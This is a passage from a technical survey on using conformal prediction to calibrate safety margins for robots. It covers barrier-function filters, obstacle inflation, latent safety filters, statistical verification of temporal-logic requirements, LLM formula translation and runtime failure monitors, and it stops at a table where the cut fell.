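A robot alone in a room can still crash if it moves differently from what its model predicts, or if its camera misses a chair. The safety theorem for planning around pedestrians doesn't cover the first problem because it assumes the robot's own motion is exactly predictable. A safety filter changes a proposed action only when the action might lead to an unsafe state. It can check actions from a learned policy, a planner or a human operator, but it relies on predictions, so it needs a bound on their error.

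### The barrier rule and its tightened form

Many filters use a barrier function h, which gives every state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. For a robot near a wall, h can be the clearance in metres. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) states the standard rule for a robot that acts in discrete steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

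In each step, h may shrink by at most a fraction γ. With γ = 0.2, a robot 1 metre from the wall may move to 0.80 metres, then 0.64, then 0.51. It slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall. If a proposed action would break the rule, the filter typically substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

The filter can only check the rule on the predicted next state. Suppose the true next state is at most q away from the predicted one, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

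h(true next state) ≥ h(predicted next state) − Lq.

The original rule therefore holds for the true state if the filter demands

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state) + Lq.

With h = 1, γ = 0.2, L = 1 and q = 0.15, the predicted h must be at least 0.95 rather than 0.80, so the robot may plan to move at most 5 centimetres closer to the wall instead of 20.

| Clearance now (m) | Lowest predicted clearance, exact model (m) | Lowest predicted clearance, q = 0.15 (m) | Effect of the tightened rule |
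|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | may approach by 5 cm |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | may hold its distance |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | must back away by 5 cm |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | must back away by 15 cm |

The robot can't plan to stay closer than Lq/γ, which is 0.75 metres here, or five times the error bound. A larger γ would reduce this distance, but the robot would brake later and might have no action left that satisfies the rule. The proof assumes such an action always exists.

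Part of this caution is unnecessary, because an error of 15 centimetres parallel to the wall does not change the clearance. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calibrates the error in the barrier condition instead of the error in the next state.

### Calibrating the bound on whole runs

To get q from data, a designer can record N runs, take the largest next-state error in each, and set q to the value at the usual conformal rank. With probability at least 1−ε, every error in a new run is at most q. When this holds and the robot starts in a safe state, the tightened rule keeps it safe at the next step and, by induction, until the run ends.

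This argument requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. But the filter changes what the robot does, and the model may be less accurate for the new actions.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example in which adding the calibrated margin to the filter makes a safe robot unsafe. A robot on a line must keep its position x at zero or above. The model predicts that velocity equals the command, but the true velocity is −(1 + x) times the command, so the controls work backwards. During calibration the command is always −0.3, which moves the robot away from danger, and every run is safe. For two-second runs and a 90 per cent target, the calibrated error is about 1.34. With that margin and γ = 0.5, the continuous-time form of the filter requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. This is positive for every starting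 position between 0 and 1, so the filter drives the robot into the unsafe region in every run, and the model error always exceeds 1.34.

Few robots have reversed controls, and the same paper's other tests were milder. In one, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles that deflected its motion. The error bound was meant to cover the worst error in 90 per cent of runs, and each figure comes from 500 runs.

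| How the margin was set | Coverage | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with the filter on | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, plus an allowance for each change of margin | 99.8% | 100% |

Having a margin mattered a great deal here. Only the last method comes with a proof, but the exact validity of the margin made no difference to collisions. The three margins were within 6 per cent of one another, and the tightened rule allows for an error pointing straight at the obstacle, which is rare.

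### Typical states, all states and all time

Before engineers calibrated error bounds, they usually assumed a bound that held for every state and action. With such a bound, the induction applies at every time step, so the robot stays safe forever. A conformal bound on runs is weaker.

First, it covers the states that runs typically visit. Checking all states by sampling is rarely practical. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that the number of samples its method requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. As a rough illustration, ten values per variable give 100 combinations for a position on a floor, which has two variables, and a trillion for a drone with twelve.

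Second, the bound covers runs of a fixed length. Suppose q covers the worst error in 95 per cent of one-minute runs, and the robot works for eight hours. Even if every minute resembled a calibration run, about 24 of the 480 minutes would contain an error above q. Most of these errors might be harmless, but the proof would no longer rule out a collision. To cover the whole day at 95 per cent by dividing the 5 per cent failure probability equally among the minutes, the designer would need at least 480/0.05 − 1 = 9,599 calibration runs. Those runs would also have to start in the kinds of states that the robot reaches by the end of earlier minutes. A guarantee of safety for all time therefore needs an additional assumption about the errors, however many runs the designer records.

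One remedy is to keep the robot where its model is accurate. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) allows only backup plans that stay within a chosen limit on model error. A smaller limit reduces the margin the filter needs but also permits fewer plans. The paper proves safety "at all times" with a chosen probability, but it assumes a valid map of the model's errors, which calibration on finite runs does not provide.

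### Inflating detected obstacles

The same reasoning applies to errors in camera-based perception. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) added perception error to the barrier condition and related the worst error to how densely the training data covered the states. A simpler method is to enlarge the box around each detected obstacle by q on every side. If the enlarged boxes contain the real obstacles, a robot that stays outside them does not collide.

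The difficulty is choosing the positions from which to measure the detector's errors. A planner steers the robot toward space that looks free, so it can steer toward a chair the detector missed. Errors that are rare across a room may therefore be common along the robot's path.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, avoid this problem by giving each environment a single score.

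1. They simulate 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres, each with one to five chairs.
2. In every room, a pre-trained detector draws boxes around the chairs it detects from a fixed set of 2,000 positions.
3. The room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain every visible chair from all of these positions.
4. The conformal threshold over the 400 scores is the enlargement q. They choose the rank so that the guarantee holds for this fixed calibration set with 99 per cent confidence.

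In a new room from the same distribution, the enlarged boxes contain the visible chairs from every sampled position at once, with probability at least 1−ε. The bound therefore holds for any route the planner chooses through those positions, and changing the planner does not require recalibration.

This guarantee requires a large margin. With ε = 0.15, q was 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres when calibrating on the average over positions. A robot that kept 0.75 metres from every box could not get through many rooms. But since all the enlarged boxes are valid together, a chair must lie where they overlap, and the area marked as occupied shrinks as the robot looks around. Suppose a chair extends from 3.0 to 3.5 metres along a wall. If one view marks 2.4 to 4.1 metres as occupied and a second marks 2.9 to 4.6, the robot need only avoid 2.9 to 4.1.

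Dixit and colleagues tested both calibrations in 100 new simulated rooms. They then changed the planner to put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal.

| Calibration | Planner | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | original | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | changed | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position in each room | original | 0% | 0% |
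| Worst position in each room | changed | 2% | 0% |

With average calibration, the robot missed more obstacles under the changed planner but collided less often, so a good collision record with one planner is poor evidence about another. With the worst-case method, the robot missed far fewer obstacles than the 15 per cent allowed, which suggests that the method's margin was larger than these planners needed. The robot also reached the goal slightly less often with this method than with the alternatives.

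Fine-tuning the detector on some of the rooms reduced the margin but left fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for each, q was 0.64 metres and the robot reached the goal in 94 per cent of tests. With 300 for tuning and 100 for calibration, q rose to 0.93 metres, because a smaller calibration set needs a stricter threshold for the same confidence, and the robot reached the goal in only 76 per cent of tests.

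The team also ran a four-legged robot through 30 arrangements of real chairs, using a 0.73-metre margin obtained in simulation. The robot avoided collisions in 90 per cent of trials, against a target of 85 per cent. With average calibration, it missed an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because the real rooms had four to eight chairs of types absent from the calibration set. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* suggests robust conformal methods for such gaps between simulation and reality.

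The guarantee has two other limits, even in simulation. It covers only the 2,000 sampled camera positions, and perception errors could in principle be larger between them. It also assumes that obstacles don't move, so a room with people in it would also require forecasts of their motion.

### Reachable sets with calibrated error

Clearance alone can be a misleading barrier function. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from a wall it still has clearance, but a crash is inevitable. Reachability analysis accounts for this with a value function V, the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. V is negative in every state from which the robot cannot avoid failure, including the car's state in this example.

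For a robot that does not know its exact state, *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) computes a tube of possible errors around the estimated state and uses the lowest safety margin in that tube. For obstacle avoidance, this means inflating the obstacle by the tube. The guarantee covers a finite period.

Computing V exactly is practical only for systems with few state variables, so engineers often train a neural network to approximate it. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) apply conformal prediction to such learned safety analyses. The basic idea is to run the learned safe policy from N sampled starting states and score each state by how much the network overestimated the margin. The robot then treats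 a state as safe only when the network's value exceeds q, the conformal threshold of these scores.

As with the risk threshold for picking up groceries, the resulting guarantee limits the share of all sampled states that are both unsafe and treated as safe. A designer who wants to limit the share of unsafe states among those treated as safe has to verify that limit on states drawn from that group.

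### Filters inside a learned world model

It is hard to write a barrier function by hand that keeps a robot from toppling a tower of blocks, so latent safety filters learn one from images. Their world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how this state changes with the robot's actions. One network learns to recognise failures in latent states, and another learns V from runs simulated by the world model. When V for the predicted next state is too low, a learned safe policy takes over.

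If the training data contain few failures, the world model may predict a harmless outcome for a dangerous action. UNISafe, the system in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore treats high uncertainty as a failure. It measures how much several networks disagree about the next latent state, excluding the randomness that each network predicts. If the disagreement exceeds a calibrated threshold, the filter counts the state as unsafe, so the safe policy learns to steer away before reaching it.

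In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The team ran 1,000 trials per method.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with expected randomness included | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

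UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy, but one trial in five still failed. The threshold's guarantee ensures only that most steps in most familiar runs fall below the threshold. Like the detector for unusual pedestrians described earlier, it controls false alarms but does not limit the failure rate. The team claims an assurance only for this component of the filter.

Calibration still helped to find a useful threshold. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 per cent.

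Disagreement among networks is a poor warning sign when they all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car entering a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi, the method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), also failed. It adjusts the switching threshold according to how much the learned safety value changes after each new observation. Its guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe, so it doesn't limit unsafe actions that the function rates as safe. In the slippery area, the function wrongly rated the car as getting safer.

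Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal prediction turns recent errors into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the predicted state. A cap, calibrated on whole runs, keeps the search near states covered by the model's training data. In the slippery area, the errors rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

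They also ran 480 hardware trials in which an arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded actions, half of them from failed attempts, and counted the failures each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best older filter. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also prevented many failures. In simulation with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled before finishing the task.

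The theorem behind the new method is much weaker than these results. With the hardware settings, in at least 75 per cent of runs, the share of steps with an error above the radius is at most 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. In a 100-step run, this allows errors above the radius in 62 per cent of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions by the filter. They claim no formal safety guarantee, so the evidence for the method comes from the trials.

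### Margins that depend on the situation

The filters with a fixed q use the same margin in a wide hall and a cluttered doorway. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, train a small network to choose the margin at each waypoint from 20 features, such as passage width and obstacle density. Calibration on separate data then adds a constant offset to this margin.

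The tests used five simulated maps with degraded sensing, in which the robot's laser scanner missed some glass, obstacles were partly hidden, and the robot's position estimate drifted. Planning without a margin succeeded in about 78 per cent of runs. A fixed conformal margin raised this to 87.8 per cent but lengthened paths by 12.2 per cent. Planning with the learned margin succeeded in 91.5 per cent of runs and lengthened paths by 4.5 per cent. The learned margin let the robot pass closer to obstacles in wide passages and kept it farther from them at doorways and corners.

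The guarantee does not imply these measured success rates. The team calibrated at a 90 per cent level on individual waypoints, and a path through the narrowest map had about 69 of them, so the guarantee does not cover whole paths.

For object detection, Kumar and colleagues' intervals around box edges were 46 to 54 per cent narrower than standard conformal intervals, with average coverage of about 90 per cent. For image classification, their prediction sets were 4.7 to 9.9 per cent smaller, but coverage was slightly below the 90 per cent target on all five datasets. One likely reason is that the software lowers the threshold by averaging several scores around the conformal rank, most of them below it.

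In the detection tests, coverage was also lower for large objects (84.7 per cent) than for small ones (94.2 per cent), partly because the team set a lower target for large objects. Large objects have the widest intervals, so lowering their target saves the most space. But an object often looks large because it is close, so a robot using these intervals to avoid collisions could have the least protection from the nearest obstacles.

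## Statistical verification of requirements over time

A safety filter enforces a condition at every step, but many tasks also have deadlines or require actions in a certain order. Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. They can measure how well each run of the finished robot met the requirement, and use conformal prediction to bound how well the next run will meet it.

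### One requirement and its margin

Suppose a robot must reach its goal within 10 seconds and never come closer than 1 metre to a person. If reaching the goal means getting within 0.5 metres of it, the formula is

F[0,10] (0.5 − distance to goal ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,10] (distance to nearest person − 1 ≥ 0).

F means "at some time in the interval", G means "at every time in the interval", and ∧ means "and". The robustness value measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula. At a single moment, the value of each condition is the expression to the left of "≥ 0". F takes the largest value over the interval, G takes the smallest, and ∧ takes the smaller of the values of its two parts. A run satisfies the requirement if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

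Here is an invented run, sampled every two seconds.

| Time (s) | Distance to goal (m) | Goal value (m) | Distance to person (m) | Clearance value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −5.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | −4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −2.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The largest goal value is 0.3 and the smallest clearance value is 0.2, so the run satisfies the requirement with a margin of 0.2 metres. If the robot had got no closer than 0.9 metres to the goal by the deadline, the largest goal value and the margin would both be −0.4 metres.

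The margin depends on how the engineer writes the conditions. If one condition is measured in metres and another in metres per second, the smaller margin is not necessarily the more serious problem. Sampling every two seconds could also miss a closer approach between samples.

### Testing before deployment

Statistical verification runs the complete system N times under the conditions of use and computes the margin of each run. If the nonconformity score is the negative of the margin, the usual conformal rank gives a lower bound on the next run's margin. Exhaustive verification, which checks every possible behaviour, is rarely feasible for a robot that contains large neural networks. The statistical runs already include the robot's effect on the people around it, so the engineer doesn't need a model of how people react.

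With 99 runs and ε = 0.01, the bound is the smallest of the 99 margins. The guarantee is an average over test campaigns, each made up of 99 test runs and one new run. In at least 99 per cent of campaigns, the new margin is no smaller than the smallest test margin. Some of these campaigns include a failed test, which makes the bound negative, so the bound does not guarantee that the new run succeeds. The guarantee therefore means that at most 1 per cent of campaigns consist of 99 successes followed by a failure. Engineers cannot conclude from 99 successes alone that the next run will succeed with probability at least 99 per cent.

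A robot can pass 99 tests in a row even if its true success rate is below 99 per cent. With a true rate of 98 per cent, it passes 99 independent tests in a row 13.5 per cent of the time, and passing them does not make its next run more likely to succeed. If a team made small changes after each failed campaign of 99 tests but the true rate stayed at 98 per cent, the robot would have a 77 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten campaigns.

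Someone approving a particular robot will usually want a stronger statement, such as 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is at least 99 per cent. If the true rate were lower, the chance of N successes in a row would be less than 0.99ᴺ. This has to be at most 0.05, so

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 runs without a failure. With only 99 runs, the confidence is 63 per cent.

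### What the margins add to a binomial test

The calculation that gives 299 is a binomial test, which needs only the number of successes and failures. Conformal prediction gives the same number if the engineer asks for a guarantee that holds for a fixed calibration set, so it has no advantage over the older test for a yes-or-no verdict.

The conformal form has the advantage of also bounding the margin. Suppose the three smallest margins in 299 runs are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.10 metres. A binomial test can check whether runs keep a margin of at least 0.08 metres, but only if the engineer chose that figure before testing. The conformal bound takes the figure from the data.

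| Margin used as the bound | Value in this example | Share of future runs with at least this margin, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.03 m | 99.0% |
| Second smallest | 0.08 m | 98.4% |
| Third smallest | 0.10 m | 97.9% |

The engineer must choose the row before seeing the margins, because the stated confidence level doesn't hold for a row picked afterwards for its result. The bound is also informative after a failure. If the smallest margin had been −0.05 metres, the engineer could still conclude that at least 99 per cent of runs meet the requirement or miss it by no more than 5 centimetres. To support a 99 per cent success rate with the same confidence, a binomial test needs 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail.

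### Checking a run while it is under way

A robot that succeeds in 99 per cent of its runs will still fail sometimes, and an engineer may want to detect those failures early. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use a neural network to forecast the rest of a run from what has happened so far. They then bound the effect of forecast errors in one of two ways.

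The direct method calibrates the final margin. The score of each recorded run is its forecast margin minus its true margin, so a high score means that the forecast was too optimistic. With probability at least 1−ε,

true margin ≥ forecast margin − q.

The indirect method splits the failure level over the H forecast steps and puts a prediction region around each future state. It then computes the margin using the worst state in each region.

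Suppose that four seconds into a run, the network forecasts a distance of 1.25 metres to the nearest person at six seconds, and every other part of the requirement has a larger margin. The required distance is 1 metre, so the forecast margin is 0.25 metres. If q is 0.15 for the direct method, the lower bound on the margin is 0.10 metres, and the monitor can confirm the run. If the region at six seconds has a radius of 0.30 metres, the distance could be as small as 0.95 metres, so the indirect method can't confirm it. But the indirect method does show that the problem is the clearance at six seconds, and the robot could slow down.

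| | Direct method | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum calibration runs for ε = 0.05 and H = 200 | 19 | 3,999 |
| Bound on the margin | tighter | looser |
| Identifies the condition at risk | no | yes |
| After a change of requirement | recompute the scores | reuse the regions, if the horizon is unchanged |

Neither method requires retraining the forecaster for a new requirement.

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs, 100 test runs and a target of 95 per cent. The direct bound held in 96 test runs. With either method, every run that the monitor confirmed did satisfy the requirement, but the indirect bounds were lower.

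They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in the CARLA driving simulator on a long left turn. They had only 200 calibration runs for each controller, so they could use only the direct method. One requirement limited the car's distance from the lane centre to 2.25 metres after the first ten seconds. The other required a car more than 1.25 metres off centre to come back inside that distance within five seconds and stay there for another five.

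| Controller | Requirement | Bound held | Runs without a false confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Stay near the centre | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Imitation learning | Return to the centre | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Learned barrier function | Stay near the centre | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Learned barrier function | Return to the centre | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The result of 92 is within the range expected by chance for samples of this size. The third column is a better test of the theorem than the last, because a monitor that never confirmed any run would score 100 in the last column.

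The guarantee holds on average over all runs, so it may not hold among runs that start as badly as the current one. It also covers only a single check, at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that checks every second has more chances to confirm a run wrongly, so the designer would have to calibrate all the checks together.

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case margin triggers a safety override. The override changes the rest of the run, so a forecast calibrated on runs without overrides no longer applies once the override begins.

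### When the simulator differs from reality

Engineers often run hundreds of tests in a simulator because real ones are slow or dangerous. The real robot's runs then follow a different distribution from the simulated ones. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ρ, coverage falls by at most ρ.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, restore the original target by calibrating at a stricter level. For total variation, their formula amounts to using the score at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−ε+ρ)⌉, which requires

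N ≥ 1/(ε − ρ) − 1.

The data requirement grows without limit as the shift approaches the failure level. For a target of 95 per cent:

| Shift ρ | Guarantee with the ordinary threshold | Minimum runs to restore 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 24 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 49 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 99 |
| 0.05 | 90% | impossible |

Strict targets are therefore the hardest to transfer from a simulator. For a 99 per cent target, even a shift of 0.01 makes a finite bound impossible.

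A small physical difference can produce a large total variation distance. If the real floor is slightly more slippery, every real trajectory may differ from every simulated one, and the distance could be close to 1. However, only the shift in the scores matters, and it can never be larger than the shift in the trajectories.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated Franka arm that had to move a box to a target and show it to a human inspector on the way, without moving it too fast near the inspector. To create a shift, they moved the range of starting positions by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. The total variation distance between the two sets of starting positions is 0.0975, but they estimated a shift of only 0.051 in the direct method's scores. The indirect methods exceeded their target of 80 per cent with and without an allowance for the shift, because they were already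 conservative. In a simpler test with noisy aircraft altitudes, the direct method reached 80 per cent only with the allowance.

Both sides of the Franka comparison were simulated, and the team left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box. They also estimated the shift from 800 runs under the new conditions. An engineer with 800 real runs could calibrate on those directly, without needing a bound on the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to drone swarms, where a shift might come from one drone that ignores the common control strategy. The paper acknowledges that the size of the shift is often unknown in practice and treats it as a setting that the engineer adjusts, so the guarantee depends on a guess.

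### Carrying out a formula with a language model

Writing a complete formula for a household task is tedious because every condition must refer to positions and objects. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) instead describes each sub-task in ordinary words and combines the sub-tasks using linear temporal logic, which specifies the order of events without exact times. For example, a formula may require the robot to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered either an apple or a drink.

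Their system, HERACLEs, divides the work between two planners. A symbolic planner reads the formula and chooses the next sub-task, such as "deliver a drink to location E". A language-model planner then chooses the robot's actions one at a time. Calibration uses the worst score over a whole mission, as in KnowNo. If a prediction set contains more than one action, the robot first asks the symbolic planner for a different sub-task that would also advance the mission. In the example, it might fetch the apple if it is unsure which drink to take. It asks a person only if there is no alternative. The robot also requests a different sub-task if an obstacle blocks its chosen action.

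According to the theorem, the robot completes at least a fraction 1−ε of new missions. Besides KnowNo's premises, it assumes that every mission is feasible and that the symbolic planner finds a solution whenever one exists. Switching sub-tasks raises the same difficulty as retrying with a new order in a robot team, because the robot switches partly based on its prediction sets, while the calibration sequences consist of correct decisions and do not include this selection.

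The team compared HERACLEs with SayCan, a planner that receives the whole mission in ordinary language. They switched off conformal prediction and requests for help, and used GPT-3.5 for both planners.

| Missions | HERACLEs: correct plans | SayCan: correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| 25 with one sub-task | 96% | 96% |
| 15 with two sub-tasks | 93% | 40% |
| 71 with four to six sub-tasks | 93% | 14% |

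The advantage comes entirely from dividing the mission into sub-tasks. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3.5 on the undivided missions. Wang and colleagues also report that HERACLEs needed much less help than KnowNo at the same mission success rate, and they attribute this mainly to the same division. The method still requires someone to write the formula correctly.

### Translating instructions into formulas

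A language model can also write the formula, but a grammatically valid formula may have the wrong time limit or apply a condition to the wrong part of the task. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that accepts or withholds each translation. A prediction set with several formulas would be of little use because a planner can execute only one.

Their score combines two checks. In the first, a language model translates the formula back into ordinary language, and another model judges how well the result matches the instruction. In the second, the translator repeats the translation five times, and the software measures how many of the results are logically equivalent. The software accepts a formula if its combined score is at most a threshold. The threshold is the highest one for which

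(wrong formulas accepted in calibration + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ ε.

With 200 calibration instructions and ε = 0.10, the threshold may admit at most 19 wrong formulas. If the instructions are exchangeable, the probability that a translation is both wrong and accepted by the software is then at most 10 per cent.

The team tested this with GPT-5.2, which received 20 worked examples and incorrectly translated 48 per cent of the instructions into signal temporal logic. At ε = 0.10, the share of instructions with an accepted but wrong formula averaged 7 to 10 per cent across three levels of difficulty. With an ordinary coverage threshold on the same scores, the share was 33 to 37 per cent.

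This limit applies to all instructions, not only to those with accepted formulas. When the team calibrated all the levels together, the software accepted 35 per cent of translations. A 10 per cent limit on all instructions then allows up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas to be wrong, which is too many for a robot that works near people. With a more accurate translator, a fine-tuned model that was wrong about 15 per cent of the time in a related spatial language, the software accepted 89 per cent of translations at the same limit.

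Repeating the translation does not catch every error. When all five translations agreed, they were still wrong in 37.5 per cent of cases. The benchmark also contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. No score based only on the instruction and its translation can identify the intended meaning, so the user would have to clarify it. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier method named ConformalNL2LTL builds a formula in steps and passes uncertain steps to a stronger model or to the user.

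Changes in the instructions also weaken the limit. When the team calibrated on the hardest instructions and tested on medium ones, the rate of accepted errors rose to 15 per cent. A filter for unusual instructions made no difference, because the medium instructions did not look unusual.

### A verified robot with the wrong formula

Suppose the translator turns the first requirement in this section into "keep 1 metre away from people until you reach the goal". The robot reaches the goal, then reverses to turn around and comes within 0.6 metres of someone waiting there. The margin under the intended formula is −0.4 metres, but the run satisfies the translated formula because its clearance condition ended when the robot arrived.

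If the robot did this in all 299 test runs, every run would pass. The engineer could correctly state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of runs satisfy the translated formula, even though none of the test runs satisfies the intended one. More runs would only increase the confidence, since the software would check them against the same wrong formula. To find the error, someone who knows what the user wanted has to read the formula or watch some of the runs without relying on their computed margins.

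If translation errors lead the robot to accept a wrong formula for at most 10 per cent of instructions, and it violates a correct one in at most 1 per cent of runs, the union bound implies that it acts against the user's intention in at most 11 per cent of cases. Lowering the bound on violations to 0.1 per cent would require 2,995 runs without a failure at the same 95 per cent confidence, but would reduce the total only to 10.1 per cent.

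## Detecting failures of learned policies during execution

Tests before deployment estimate how often a robot fails, but they don't identify the run that is going wrong now. If the requirement is a written formula, a monitor can forecast during the run the margin by which the robot will satisfy or violate it. But few people would write a formula for a task like folding a towel well, and a learned policy can fail at such a task in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show several failures of a single policy that had to put a square onto a peg. It dropped the square early in some runs and late in others, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up.

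A failure monitor runs alongside the policy. At each moment it computes a score from the camera images, the planned actions or the policy's internal activations, and a higher score means the run looks more like a failure. When the score exceeds a threshold, an alarm pauses the robot or calls a person. Unlike a robot that rejects all its proposed actions in advance, this one is already moving, so the alarm has to come early enough to prevent an accident, such as dropping a mug.

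### A threshold that changes during the run

Scores vary even during a successful run. For example, grasping a mug may produce higher scores than carrying it. Functional conformal prediction therefore sets a separate threshold for every moment of the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes these thresholds from successful runs only.

1. Extend the shorter runs to a common length by repeating their last score, then split the runs into two groups.
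2. In the first group, compute the mean score μ_t at each moment t.
3. In the same group, compute the spread σ_t, the largest distance from the mean at that moment, leaving out the most unusual runs.
4. For each run in the second group, compute its worst scaled deviation, D = max over t of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t, where s_t is the score at moment t.
5. Take the value h at the usual conformal rank among these deviations. The threshold at moment t is μ_t + hσ_t.

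Suppose a robot puts a mug in a cupboard, the second group has 19 runs, and ε = 0.05. Then h is the largest of the 19 deviations, say 1.5.

| Moment | Mean score | Spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Grasping | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Placing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.45 is normal while the robot grasps the mug but triggers an alarm while it places it.

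The proof is the same as the one for an episode's worst score, with D as the single number for each run. The limit on false alarms therefore applies to the whole run, no matter how often the monitor checks.

Park and colleagues compared this changing threshold with a constant conformal one. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For π0, a vision-language-action model, balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 89 per cent with the changing threshold and 73 per cent with the constant one. For OpenVLA, another such model, both gave 85 per cent.

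### False alarms and missed failures

Calibrating a monitor on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration uses no failed runs. The detector for unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour has the same limitation. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate on dangerous cases instead, aiming to give a warning in at least a fraction 1−ε of the situations that would become unsafe if nobody intervened.

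One application by Luo and colleagues warns drivers when another car will come too close. A simulator predicts the distance to the nearest car, and the system warns if it is small. Suppose the largest predicted distance in 19 recorded dangerous situations is 6 metres, and the system warns at 6 metres or less. By the usual rank argument, the probability that it gives no warning in a new dangerous situation is at most 1/20. This guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, though there will be more unnecessary warnings. A system that always warned would also satisfy the guarantee, so the false-alarm rate matters too. Luo and colleagues report rates below 1 per cent in many of their tests on driving and robotic grasping.

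Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 200 fail, and ε = 0.05.

| Calibrated on | False alarms in 800 successful runs | Missed failures in 200 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | at most 40 on average | anywhere from 0 to 200 |
| Failed runs | anywhere from 0 to 800 | at most 10 on average |

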